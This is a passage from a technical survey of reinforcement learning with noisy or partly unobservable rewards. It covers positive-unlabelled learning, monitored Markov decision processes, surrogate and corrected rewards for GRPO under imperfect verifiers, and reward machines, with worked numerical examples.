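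In their model only positive examples ever get a label, so there are no false alarms. They also assume that labelled examples are "selected completely at random", meaning that every positive example has the same probability c of getting a label, whatever its attributes. Then, for an example with attributes x,

P(positive given x) = P(labelled given x) / c

This is the division by v from the robot example. As with other constant error rates, a designer who only needs to rank examples doesn't have to know c.

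Elkan and Noto estimate c by training a model to predict which examples have labels and averaging its predictions over the labelled ones. In a simulation with 500 positive and 1,000 negative points, they labelled 20% of the positives. Averaging over just 20 labelled points gave an estimate of 0.1928.

The derivation assumes that each labelled example's attributes made it certain to be positive. This is nearly true when positive and negative examples look different, but not when the outcome depends on chance. If all attempts in the dark area look alike, the model predicts a report with probability 0.10 for each. The estimate of c is then 0.10, and the designer concludes that the robot never fails there. Like estimating error rates from anchor points, the method has the weakness of attributing all the randomness to the detector.

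A designer cannot recover the overall success rate from a file of reported successes and a separate sample of attempts without also recording how many attempts produced those successes. Elkan and Noto point out that their estimate of that rate needs a single sample containing both reported successes and other attempts.

According to the survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), most methods in the field assume constant visibility because this reduces the problem to ordinary classification. The assumption fails for the robot because the camera sees a larger share of pickups in the lit area. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) describes the assumption as unlikely to hold in many situations.

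A weaker assumption lets visibility vary with attributes the designer has recorded, such as the light level, so the designer divides by a different v for each case. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) reports that this weighting gave better predictions than assuming one constant when visibility varied. The designer still has to estimate each visibility, and within each area the reports again identify only a product. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* criticises existing methods for either needing these estimates or making overly restrictive assumptions about labelling. Even the weaker assumption fails if visibility also depends on something nobody recorded, such as the item's size.

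### Monitored Markov decision processes

A learner can sometimes do something about silence, such as switch on a light or wait for a supervisor. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, model this choice. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the learner sees the current state, takes an action and receives a reward, and the next state depends only on the current state and the action. In the monitored version, the monitor that may hide the reward is a second process with its own states, actions and rewards. Each step goes as follows:

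1. The learner sees the state of the environment, such as its own position, and the state of the monitor, such as whether the owner is at home.
2. It chooses an action for each, for example "wash the dishes" and "ask for feedback".
3. The environment generates a true reward. The monitor generates a reward of its own, often a small cost for using it, which the learner always sees.
4. The monitor shows the learner either a number for the environment's reward or the symbol ⊥, which means "unobserved".
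5. Both states change. What the learner did in the environment can affect the monitor, for instance if it walked to a sensor or pressed a button.

The learner's goal is to maximize the total of true rewards and monitor rewards, including the true rewards it never saw. Because the monitor's state doesn't affect the true reward, a household robot can apply what it learned under supervision even when nobody is watching.

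In earlier work on "active" reinforcement learning, the learner could always see the reward by accepting a fixed penalty. In this framework, a request to see the reward may fail, and getting an observation may take several steps. The framework also differs from those with hidden states, such as the one in *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations* (Ryabchenko and Mou, 2025), where each action sets the probability of seeing the full state.

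A learner that treats an unseen reward (⊥) as 0 can end up preferring a losing behavior. In a small example, it can travel back and forth between places A and B, where one move earns +2 and the other −10, or between B and C, where the moves earn +1 and −1. There is no penalty for asking to see a reward. The learner can ask on the +2 move but not on the −10 move, so the round trip between A and B seems to earn 2 when it actually loses 8. The learner therefore prefers it to the trip between B and C, which breaks even.

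### Five ways to treat an unobserved reward

Parisi and colleagues tested five ways of handling ⊥ on a grid of nine cells. The learner gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 0.2 for each monitored step. In the "simple" task, it can ask for monitoring at any step. The "penalty" task adds cells with a penalty of 10. The "button" task keeps those cells, but the learner must press a button in one corner to switch monitoring on or off. In all three tasks, a learner following the best policy reaches the goal with as little monitoring as possible.

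| Treatment of ⊥ | Simple | Penalty | Button | What the learner does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as 0 | Fails | Fails | Fails | Crosses penalty cells unmonitored, then pays to see the goal's reward |
| Skip the update | Fails | Fails | Fails | Always seeks monitoring, and acts at random when it is off |
| Learn separate values for the two rewards and maximise their sum | Optimal | Optimal | Fails | Walks into a wall in one cell |
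| Learn separate values and put the environment's reward first | Optimal | Optimal | Fails | Never switches monitoring off |
| Fill in the average reward seen for that state and action | Optimal | Optimal | Optimal | Goes safely to the goal and switches monitoring off on the way |

Every method settled on the same policies within 10,000 steps in all 100 runs. Skipping steps with no visible reward fails even though it never uses a false reward, because the learner gets no practice at acting without a monitor. Filling in the average succeeds because the learner keeps one estimate for each state and action and uses it whether or not the monitor is on. Learning still took longer than with every reward visible, up to twice as long when the rewards were noisy.

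Parisi and colleagues prove that this last method finds an optimal policy, given enough exploration, under three conditions. The learner must be able to get from any combination of environment and monitor states to any other. It must have some way to see the reward for every state and action in the environment. And the monitor must be truthful, meaning that it shows either the true reward or ⊥.

A truthful monitor could still fail to report failures more often than it fails to report successes. The stored averages would then be too high wherever luck affects the reward, just as the camera that reported more failures than pickups gave an average that was too low. The proof relies on the average of the seen rewards approaching the true average, so whether the monitor reports a reward must also be unrelated to the outcome. Truthfulness rules out false alarms and misses, and *Generalization in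 Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (published version 2026) leaves noisy and adversarial rewards to future work. These guarantees therefore do not cover a test suite that sometimes crashes and sometimes gives the wrong verdict.

### Rewards that nobody can ever see

Some rewards stay hidden whatever the learner does, for example because a room has no camera. The problem is still solvable, in the sense defined earlier, if one policy is optimal under every reward function that fits the observations. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* calls the problem hopeless if every policy is optimal under at least one of those reward functions. This happens when the monitor never shows any reward.

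Many problems fall in between. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* describes a learner that can go up to some gold bars, right to a snake, or left to something it can never observe, which is either a snake or a more valuable treasure. Going right is clearly worse than going up, but the learner can never find out whether going left is better. If the gold were worth the maximum possible reward, the problem would be solvable, because nothing on the left could be worth more.

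For such cases the paper uses a minimax-optimal policy, the policy that is best if every reward the learner can never see has its lowest possible value. The learner therefore goes up, which is safe but can lower its average reward. Suppose the treasure is worth 1, the gold 0.1 and the snake −10. A learner that maximised its average reward would go left if it thought the treasure was at least 92% likely, while the minimax learner would still go up at 99%.

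For a yes-or-no event, the lowest possible value is 0, so the minimax rule also scores hidden attempts as failures. Unlike the mistake in the dark warehouse, it does so only where no attempt can ever produce a verdict. In the dark area, the camera records some pickups, and the designer can use them.

### Finding out which rewards are visible

A learner doesn't usually know in advance which rewards it can see. Learners commonly explore optimistically, assuming that untried actions give high rewards until experience shows otherwise. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) shows how this fails. In its example, a corridor has a small coin near the start and a large coin at the far end, and the learner sees what a coin is worth only if it first gives up some reward to press a button. An optimistic learner starts with high value estimates for both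 coins, so it takes the nearer one. It doesn't see the reward, so its estimate doesn't change, and it keeps taking the same coin without ever pressing the button.

One method replaces optimism with a schedule. The learner picks the combination of state and action that it has tried least often. If that count is low relative to the time elapsed, the learner goes to that state and tries the action. Otherwise it follows its best current policy. The learner therefore presses the button now and then, even though it expects to lose reward by doing so. This method provably reaches an optimal policy in the limit.

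If some rewards are never visible, however, the learner also has to decide when to stop looking. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* alternates between two kinds of episode. In "observe" episodes the learner earns an artificial bonus for trying actions whose reward it has never seen. In "optimize" episodes it assumes the worst about those rewards and collects what it can. The bonus shrinks with each silent attempt, following an upper limit on the chance of ever getting a verdict:

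upper limit = 1 − e^(−b/n)

Here n is the number of attempts, all silent, and b sets the confidence level. With b = 3, or about 95% confidence, the visibility could still be as high as 26% after ten silent attempts and 3% after 100.

The paper gives the first upper limit on how long learning takes in these problems. The number of steps on which the learner does noticeably worse than the minimax-optimal policy is at most proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest nonzero probability of seeing a reward. Lowering ρ from 100% to 5% makes the limit 20 times as large. A matching result for a simpler problem shows no method could do substantially better.

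The main experiment used a grid with a treasure, some gold, a snake and several cells whose rewards were never visible. Over 30 runs, the new method found the minimax-optimal policy both when the monitor always worked and when it showed rewards on only 5% of steps. With the 5% monitor, the method needed 30% fewer steps if it was given the monitor's behavior in advance. The method of Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling kept entering the cells with hidden rewards. Across 48 benchmark tasks, the new method did better in 43 and about equally well in five.

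The hidden cells in the main experiment were worth −10, the lowest possible reward, so the test could show the benefit of assuming the worst but not the harm when that assumption is wrong. The older method failed partly because it began with random guesses about unseen rewards. The paper notes that pessimistic first guesses would eventually have led it to the right policy. The new method has to count visits to every state, which limits it to small problems, and the researchers tuned it by hand for each task.

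### Guessing unseen rewards from similar ones

A neural network can predict rewards for states it has never visited, so it may fill in rewards that no monitor ever shows. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* tests this with a simulated robot that waters eight plants in a room of 100 cells. The robot gets a reward of 1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for watering a wet one and −0.2 for spilling water on the floor. The task has more than 10²¹ states, too many for a table of averages.

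When the robot could check its reward for a deduction of 0.2, the results matched those from the nine-cell grid. A robot that predicted rewards with a network soon stopped checking and came close to the best possible score. One that counted ⊥ as 0 always checked, and one that skipped steps that returned ⊥ checked whenever it watered.

In a second task, the robot saw rewards only in the left half of the room. By the formal definition this problem is unsolvable, because the robot cannot rule out from its observations that watering is harmful on the right. The robot still watered plants equally well on both sides, and the network's prediction error on the right was 1.004 times its error on the left. It succeeded because the plants on both sides were the same kind. The designers knew this, but the robot could not have established it from its observations.

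The researchers then added cacti to the right half only. The robot loses 1 each time it waters a cactus. The cacti looked different from the plants, but the robot watered them about as often. The ratio of the prediction error on the right to that on the left rose above two billion. The ratio is this large mostly because the error on the left was tiny, but the robot's behaviour was plainly wrong.

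To make the robot more careful, they trained 500 networks from different random starting points. The networks agree about familiar plants but may disagree about unfamiliar ones. At each training step, the method draws ten networks and improves the policy against either the five most pessimistic or only the most pessimistic one. The original policy watered one type of unfamiliar plant 4.0 times per episode (95% interval 0.8 to 8.0). Both careful policies watered that type about a fifth as often, and watered ordinary plants 16% to 30% more often.

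Most of the benefit came from that one type, because the original policy rarely or never watered the other four. The researchers had also moved some cacti into the visible half for this test, so the robot could learn directly that watering them was bad. The experiment does not show whether the careful policies would have avoided watering the cacti if none had been visible. They would have done so only if some of the networks happened to predict a penalty that was absent from their training data.

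## Training when error rates are constant, with and without correction

Suppose the detector always gives a verdict, its error rates are constant, and the designer knows them. The designer still has to decide how much reward to give for each verdict.

### Three payouts for the same verdict

The simplest payout is the raw verdict, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

The designer could instead set the reward to the probability that the patch works, given whether it passed or failed. When the agent fixes 40% of bugs, 360 of every 480 passing patches work, as do 40 of every 520 failing ones. The reward is then 0.75 for a pass and 0.077 for a fail.

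The third payout is the "surrogate reward" of Wang and colleagues, who adapted it from the work on noisy labels. They choose the two payments so that a good patch earns 1 on average and a bad patch earns 0. With x for a pass and y for a fail, the company's test suite gives

0.90x + 0.10y = 1

0.20x + 0.80y = 0

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.70(x − y) = 1, so the payments must differ by 1/J. The solution is x = 1.143 and y = −0.286, or in general

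payout = (verdict − α)/J

On average, a good patch then earns 0.90 × 1.143 − 0.10 × 0.286 = 1, and a bad patch earns 0.20 × 1.143 − 0.80 × 0.286 = 0.

| Payout | Pass | Fail | Average for a good patch | Average for a bad patch | Average at a 40% fix rate | Average at an 80% fix rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw verdict | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Probability, set at a 40% fix rate | 0.75 | 0.077 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
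| Surrogate reward | 1.143 | −0.286 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Using the probability as the reward gives the right average only at the fix rate the company used to calculate it. If the agent's fix rate rises to 80%, the tests pass 76% of patches, and the average reward is 0.76 × 0.75 + 0.24 × 0.077 = 0.59. Updating the rewards to 0.947 for a pass and 0.333 for a failure brings the average back to 0.80. This update requires the current fix rate as well as α and β, which are all the surrogate reward needs.

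Up-to-date probabilities still undervalue improvement. At a 40% fix rate, the reward for a good patch is only 0.47 higher than for a bad one, compared with 0.70 higher under raw verdicts. In the earlier choice between a careful and a quick method, the careful method's benefit of 0.40 would shrink to 0.19, so a smaller penalty than before would be enough to make the learner reject it.

The probability is the best available guess about any single patch, with a mean squared error of 0.13, against 0.16 for the raw verdict and 0.27 for the surrogate reward. But such a guess leans towards the average of all patches, which makes good and bad patches look more alike, and a reward has to preserve the difference between them.

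### The price of an unbiased payout

The surrogate reward scales the raw verdict by 1/J, so its variance is 0.2496/0.49 = 0.51. If the company could see the event itself, the variance would be 0.24. The company therefore needs 2.1 times as many attempts to measure a fix rate with the same precision.

Wang and colleagues prove a similar result for Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the future reward for each action in each state. Q-learning still converges to the best policy with surrogate rewards. For a version that learns in phases, the upper limit on the number of samples grows by a factor of 1/J², which is 2.04 here. At J = 0.10, with α = 0.50 and β = 0.40, the surrogate rewards would be 5 for a pass and −5 for a fail, and the factor would be 100.

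Training needs more attempts because the detector makes errors. Raw verdicts vary less than corrected ones, but the difference in their averages between two policies is smaller in the same proportion, so distinguishing the policies takes the same number of attempts with either reward.

In experiments by Wang and colleagues, surrogate rewards raised a standard learning algorithm's average score on five Atari games by 84.6% when 10% of rewards were wrong and by 80.8% when 30% were. The algorithm sometimes scored higher with surrogate rewards than with the true rewards, and they conjecture that this was because the added noise made it explore more.

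They also suggest mixing the raw and surrogate rewards to reduce the variance. In the running example, an equal mix gives a reward of 1.071 for a pass and −0.143 for a fail. The variance falls from 0.51 to 0.37, and the difference in average reward between good and bad patches falls from 1 to 0.85.

Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2025), in *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, reduce the variance by using similarities between cases. They train a network to predict the distribution of observed rewards in each situation, then give the learner the most likely value as its reward instead of the observed one. Their methods had the highest score, or came within 5% of it, in 44 of 48 test settings, compared with 11 for the best earlier method.

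For a yes-or-no event, this amounts to giving a reward of 1 whenever the predicted chance of verdict 1 is above one half, and 0 otherwise. This works if the situation determines whether the event happened and both error rates are below one half. It can fail if the situation doesn't fully determine whether the event happened. For example, if the network's only input is the type of bug, and 48% of patches for that type pass, all of them get a reward of 0, including the 40% that work.

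### What GRPO does with raw verdicts

Developers commonly train language models on checked answers with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It rewards an answer for being better than the model's other answers to the same problem. One round of training goes as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, often eight.
2. The detector gives each answer a verdict.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average verdict from each verdict and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
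4. The algorithm makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely.

Suppose the agent fixes a particular bug on 40% of attempts and the groups are large. The average verdict is 0.48 and the standard deviation is √(0.48 × 0.52) = 0.50. Good patches pass 90% of the time, so their average advantage is (0.90 − 0.48)/0.50 = 0.84. For bad patches it is (0.20 − 0.48)/0.50 = −0.56. The difference between the two is the training signal:

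signal = J / standard deviation of the verdicts = 0.70/0.50 = 1.40

With no errors, it would be 1/√(0.40 × 0.60) = 2.04. False alarms add the same α to every answer's expected verdict, so subtracting the average removes α. The only remaining effects of the errors are a smaller J and a different standard deviation.

### Learning, drift or collapse

Rad and colleagues turn this signal into an equation for how the success rate changes during training. In the simplest case, with one kind of good answer and one kind of bad, it is

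rate of change of p = step size × (J / standard deviation) × [p(1 − p)]²

Only J can be negative, so p rises towards 1 if J is positive and falls towards 0 if J is negative. If J is zero, the average change is zero and the model drifts at random. If p is 0, it stays there whatever J is, because the model never produces a good answer for training to reinforce.

Their slogan for positive J is "rate, not fate", meaning that errors slow training but don't change where it ends. Solving the equation with the running example's error rates shows that the agent takes 1.5 times as long to go from 40% to 90% as it would without errors, and three times as long to go from 90% to 99%. With a perfect detector, the verdicts become nearly uniform as the agent improves, and dividing by their small standard deviation amplifies the remaining signal. Misses keep the verdicts varied even when almost every patch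 works, which removes this amplification. Errors can therefore make a run of fixed length end lower, even if they wouldn't change where an endless run ends.

The scores from Rad and colleagues' experiment, given in the earlier section on rankings, matched the predicted directions. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems with groups of eight, five times for each setting. When the runs ended after 1,410 steps, the scores at positive J were still below the error-free score, so the experiment could not show whether they would eventually reach it.

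It also compared two detectors with J = 0.3. The model solved 16.0% of held-out problems when all the errors were misses and 14.6% when all were false alarms. Gupta and Joshi conclude that false alarms do more harm than misses at equal J. GRPO's arithmetic suggests that this holds only while most answers are wrong. At the model's starting success rate of 12.8%, groups of eight give a signal about a quarter stronger with misses than with false alarms. By symmetry, the signal is stronger with false alarms once most answers are right.

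Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, tested whether more computing closes the accuracy gap. They trained two small models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, injected both kinds of error and varied the number of answers per problem. The gap persisted even with much more computing, which counts against the hope that computing can make up for a poor detector. The experiment tests the equation less directly, because using more answers per problem mainly makes each update steadier, while the predicted recovery comes from training for longer.

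### Why experiments with random flips disagree

Other researchers have trained models while flipping verdicts at random, and their conclusions range from "good enough" to large losses. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and tested it on 90 others. Each problem had three tests, and the reward was the share that passed. When the researchers flipped every result in up to 20% of groups, the test score late in training stayed within one point of the 0.890 reached without errors. With three to six runs per setting, the uncertainty is larger than one point. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

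In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) studied noisy rewards in mathematics and also flipped verdicts for whole questions. Gupta and Joshi report that their Qwen2.5-7B model scored 72.02% on the MATH-500 benchmark with 40% of questions flipped and 75.85% with none flipped.

El Mansouri and colleagues flipped each verdict separately and found bigger losses, from 0.2 to 30.7 points depending on the model, the benchmark and the error rates.

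| Experiment | What the researchers flipped | J | Score without flips | Score with flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Qwen3 8B | Whole groups | 0.80 | 88.4 | 88.3 |
| *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Qwen3 8B | Single answers | 0.80 | 88.4 | 86.3 |
| Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Whole questions | 0.20 | 75.9 | 72.0 |
| Rad and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | Single answers | 0.70 | 20.8 | 18.6 |
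| El Mansouri and colleagues, Qwen3-0.6B | Single answers | 0.70 | 74.3 | 69.4 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues, Llama-3.2-1B | Single answers | 0.70 | 65.7 | 59.8 |

Much of the disagreement comes from whether the researchers flipped whole groups of verdicts or individual ones. Flipping every verdict in a group exactly reverses the group's advantages. If 10% of groups are flipped, those groups push the model the wrong way while the other 90% push it the right way, so the average signal is 80% of the error-free signal at any success rate. If each verdict instead has its own 10% chance of being flipped, the signal is also 80% when half the answers are right, but it drops to 62% when nine in ten are.

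For example, suppose all eight answers in a group are correct. If their verdicts are all flipped together, they remain identical and produce no update. If each verdict is flipped separately, there is a 57% chance that at least one answer gets a different verdict from the others. When exactly one is marked wrong, its advantage is −2.6, and the algorithm pushes the model strongly away from a correct answer. These pushes cancel on average, but they add noise when the true signal is becoming rare.

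This explanation applies to GRPO. Lv and colleagues used an older algorithm that compares each answer with a learned prediction instead of with its group, so the tolerance they found needs a separate explanation. Tolerance also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi report that, in the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips, although J is still 0.40 at that rate and the theory predicts only slower learning.

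The other cause is the training set-up. According to Gupta and Joshi, El Mansouri and colleagues trained for a fixed number of passes through the data, with a KL penalty but without clipping, a common limit on how far one update can change an answer's probability. Restoring clipping in a short test raised the score under noise by about six points.

The penalty makes even the end point of an endless run depend on J. El Mansouri and colleagues prove this for GRPO with a fixed penalty weight. After each round, the odds of a good answer equal the starting odds times e^(signal / penalty weight). If the agent starts with 40% good answers and the weight is 1, their formula gives a final rate of about 77% with the running example's error rates. With true verdicts the rate climbs to nearly 100%, because the signal grows without limit as the agent improves and overwhelms the penalty. The signal from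 the faulty suite cannot exceed 0.70/0.30 = 2.33.

The results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. The conclusion "rate, not fate" applies to unlimited training without a penalty. Developers usually have a limited training budget, and many use a penalty, so they should expect a lower final score.

Even a small loss can show up on one measure and not on another. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, flipping 40% of groups lowered the chance of solving a problem at the first attempt from 0.814 to 0.756, but didn't change the chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. The model trained with flips could still find the solutions, but less reliably.

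### Gains from random rewards

A model's score can rise even if the detector taught it nothing. *Spurious Rewards* trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random or incorrect rewards, and its MATH-500 score rose by 15 to 20 points or more. Gupta and Joshi put the gain at 21.4 points from random rewards and 29.1 from correct ones. A random reward has J = 0, so it should give no improvement on average.

Other model families gained little or got worse, and the gains mostly vanished on a newer competition, AIME 2025. The reason is still unclear. Clipping may have reinforced the model's existing habit of reasoning in code, or the model may have already seen the benchmark. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

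Answer keys that are meant to be wrong can also contain right answers. Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Noisy Data Breaks RLVR* (2026) argues that this contamination explains why earlier studies found training robust to "100% incorrect" data. Gupta and Joshi describe one such set, in which 16.4% of the labels were correct.

The company can guard against such mistakes by training a second copy of its agent with rewards decided by coin flips. If the copy improves as much as the first, the test suite's results did not cause the improvement. Repeating the comparison with a model from another family, and on bugs that postdate the model's training data, would rule out most of the remaining explanations.

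### Backward and forward correction

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to correct GRPO for known error rates. One, backward correction, replaces the verdict with an unbiased surrogate, the same (verdict − α)/J as before. It needs both error rates, and the rewards become very large when J is small.

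Forward correction leaves the verdict unchanged and reweights each answer's contribution to the update, so that the average update points in the same direction as it would without errors. It needs only the miss rate, β. A pass gets weight β and a fail gets β − 1, which are 0.10 and −0.90 in the running example.

- A good patch has an average weight of 0.90 × 0.10 − 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.
- A bad patch has an average weight of 0.20 × 0.10 − 0.80 × 0.90 = −0.70, which is −J.

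The model therefore learns by making bad patches less likely. The probabilities of all patches sum to 1, so good ones become more likely. The method doesn't divide by J, so no weight is larger than 1. This fits what Cai and colleagues found, which is that forward correction learned faster than backward correction and stayed stable under heavier noise.

In this simple form, forward correction uses weights equal to the raw verdict minus 0.90. Subtracting a constant from every weight doesn't change the average update. If error rates are constant, the raw verdict already gives an average update in the right direction, so any benefit from the correction has to come from steadier updates or from avoiding GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

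Neither correction works if the designer applies it before GRPO standardises the rewards. Subtracting the average removes any constant shift, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor 1/J. In the running example, the surrogate rewards of 1.143 and −0.286 have an average of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.714. Standardising gives a pass an advantage of (1.143 − 0.40)/0.714 = 1.04, the same as with raw verdicts. Gupta and Joshi note that researchers therefore apply the corrections after standardisation.

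El Mansouri and colleagues change the divisor instead. They want the standard deviation of the true event, which they can estimate by taking the variance of the surrogate rewards and subtracting the part due to detector errors:

0.509 − (0.40 × 0.09 + 0.60 × 0.16)/0.49 = 0.509 − 0.269 = 0.24

Dividing by √0.24 restores the error-free signal of 2.04. In a small group the estimate can be negative, so they set a minimum.

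They tested this on GSM8K with Qwen3-0.6B and the running example's error rates. The model reached 78.4% with true verdicts, 75.7% with raw verdicts and 77.9% with both the surrogate reward and the new divisor. They also worked with Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The surrogate reward alone is enough for this variant.

| Error rates (α, β) | J | Qwen3-0.6B, raw | Qwen3-0.6B, corrected | Llama-3.2-1B, raw | Llama-3.2-1B, corrected |
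|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 74.3 | – | 65.7 | – |
| 0.05, 0.15 | 0.80 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 60.1 | 70.6 |
| 0.1, 0.2 | 0.70 | 69.4 | 71.2 | 59.8 | 71.0 |
| 0.2, 0.3 | 0.50 | 65.9 | 70.6 | 53.0 | 68.5 |
| 0.3, 0.4 | 0.30 | 62.2 | 68.3 | 50.2 | 54.7 |
| 0.4, 0.5 | 0.10 | 48.4 | 56.3 | 35.0 | 38.5 |

Correction helped at every error rate. When J was 0.50 or more, the Llama model did better with corrected verdicts than with true ones. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also regularises training, which would help the model generalise. A simpler possibility is that it weakened the KL penalty relative to the advantages. In Dr. GRPO, the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J, which changes their balance with the penalty as much as multiplying the penalty weight by J would. A run on raw verdicts with a smaller penalty weight would help test this.

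The gains were smaller with real detectors. With two reward models as detectors for GSM8K, the gains using Dr. GRPO were between 2.3 and 6.7 points. On a coding benchmark, where the reward model had a false-alarm rate of 53%, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

Their own results suggest that some of these differences could be due to chance. They also ran GRPO with the surrogate reward and the ordinary divisor. By the cancellation above, this should train exactly as raw verdicts do, yet the scores differed by 0.3, 0.8 and 3.7 points in three comparisons. The 3.7-point drop, which they take as evidence that the new divisor is necessary, looks more like variation between equivalent runs. If so, a gain of two or three points from one run is weak evidence.

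Small errors in the estimated rates do little harm here, because the group average removes any error in α and an error in J only rescales the updates. The researchers set aside 20% of the GSM8K training problems to measure the rates. By their own bound, this is enough to estimate J to within about 20–25% of its true value.

Cai and colleagues estimate the miss rate during training by having a small language model recheck some rejected answers. Gupta and Joshi report that this means rechecking about 10% of the rejections, and that the gains over an uncorrected rule-based checker were 1.2 to 2.8 points. The gain was larger, from 20.4 to 31.2, in a test where misses depended on the answer's format. But forward correction failed on answer keys containing the model's own typical mistakes, even with the true error rates, because those errors did not occur at a constant rate.

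### Estimating a separate error rate for each answer

Human feedback rarely has constant error rates. People agree that a response that ignores an explicit instruction is worse, but they may disagree about whether a distressed user needs practical advice or sympathy. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model on such feedback by estimating both error rates for each answer, using a few clean labels.

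1. A network predicts α(x) and β(x) for each answer x.
2. The method converts each noisy verdict into a recovered label, (verdict − α(x))/J(x).
3. It compares the answers and their recovered labels with the answers that have clean labels. The measure is the cheapest way to turn one collection into the other, where pairing two answers costs more if their labels or their meanings differ.
4. It adjusts the network to lower this cost.
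5. It trains the reward model on all the noisy verdicts, with a correction for the estimated rates.

The last step corrects the training loss, the penalty for a wrong prediction. If an answer has α = 0.20 and β = 0.10, the corrected loss for a positive verdict is 1.143 times the loss for a true label of 1, minus 0.143 times the loss for a true label of 0. The corrected loss, averaged over the possible verdicts, equals the loss on the true label.

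That guarantee holds only if the estimated rates are right and J(x) is positive for every answer. Most answers have one noisy verdict and no clean label, so the network's estimates depend on similar answers having similar errors. The clean labels must also come from the same mix of answers as the noisy ones, or the method will count a difference in the mix as detector error.

The search for the rates also has a weakness. Whatever rates the network predicts, a positive verdict converts to a recovered label of at least 1, and a negative verdict to one of at most 0. If the loss is squared error, the network can therefore get closest to clean labels of 0 and 1 by predicting no errors at all. Pan and colleagues rescale the losses within each batch, which may change this. But their proof that the method finds the true rates doesn't rule the problem out, because it assumes that the recovered labels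 converge to the true ones. They report that CleanRM beat other correction methods in their experiments. A designer who uses it should still check its estimated rates against an audit.

### When correction is worth its variance

Correction makes no important difference when error rates are constant, each attempt gets one verdict, and the reward includes no penalties. The corrected reward ranks policies in the same order as the raw verdict and has the same signal-to-noise ratio.

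It does matter in the cases described earlier, where the reward includes costs or a KL penalty, or where every step earns a reward. Multiplying the costs and penalties by J avoids the very large rewards that come from dividing the reward by J.

Correction also helps the company report its true fix rate, provided it has enough attempts. The raw pass rate is off by eight points however many patches the company tests, while the corrected figure becomes less noisy as the company tests more. In the running example, the corrected figure has a smaller expected squared error than the raw rate after about 40 attempts. With α = 0.50 and β = 0.40, this takes about 1,250 attempts. These numbers assume the company knows the error rates exactly, so in practice it needs more attempts.

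Correction is most valuable when error rates differ between methods and the designer knows the rates for each. In the earlier example, small patches fix 70% of bugs and whole-module rewrites fix 90%. Small patches still passed the suite more often, because its error rates were 5% on small patches and 40% on rewrites. If the company gives a reward of 3 for a pass and −2 for a fail on a rewrite, and 1.056 and −0.056 on a small patch, the average rewards are 0.90 for rewrites and 0.70 for small patches, which match the true fix rates. GRPO's standardising doesn't undo this correction, because the two methods have different rewards for a pass and a fail within the same group.

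The variance is now so high that the company would need about 610 attempts with each method before the difference reached the usual 95% threshold, compared with 29 if it could see which patches worked. Improving the tests can be more worthwhile than running more attempts. If the company halved the suite's error rates on rewrites to 20%, it would need only about 77 attempts with each method. Rewrites would then pass more often than small patches, 74% to 68%, so the company could identify the better method even from raw verdicts.

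## Rewarding a sequence of uncertain events

Many tasks require several events to happen in order. For example, an office robot earns a reward of 1 for fetching coffee and then reaching the office. Its position alone doesn't determine the reward, because the robot earns nothing for reaching the office without first fetching coffee.

A reward machine keeps track of progress through such a task. It is a finite-state machine, a small set of states joined by transitions, in which each transition has a condition on named events and a reward. The coffee task needs four states:

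| State | Meaning | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Start | No coffee yet | Coffee leads to Carrying |
| Carrying | The robot has coffee | Reaching the office leads to Accepted and pays 1 |
| Accepted | Task complete | The episode ends |
| Rejected | The robot ran into a decoration | The episode ends |

If coffee and the office are in the same cell, the machine goes straight from Start to Accepted. Once the learner observes the machine's state as well as its own position, the reward depends only on the current situation, so standard learning algorithms work.

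At each step, a labelling function detects whether each named event happened and passes the results to the machine. Parac and colleagues define a noisy labelling function as one that gives a probability for each event instead of a definite yes or no.

### How uncertainty builds up

Suppose the coffee sensor has a false-alarm rate of 2% per step, and the robot wanders for 50 steps without going near a coffee machine. The probability of no false alarms is 0.98^50, or 36%, so the machine records a false coffee 64% of the time. It has no transition from Carrying back to Start, so the mistake lasts for the rest of the episode. If the office sensor has the same false-alarm rate, the machine records the whole task as complete in 27% of these 50-step episodes. For 100-step episodes, the figure is 60%.

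A miss usually does less damage. The machine stays in Start, and the robot can go back for another reading.

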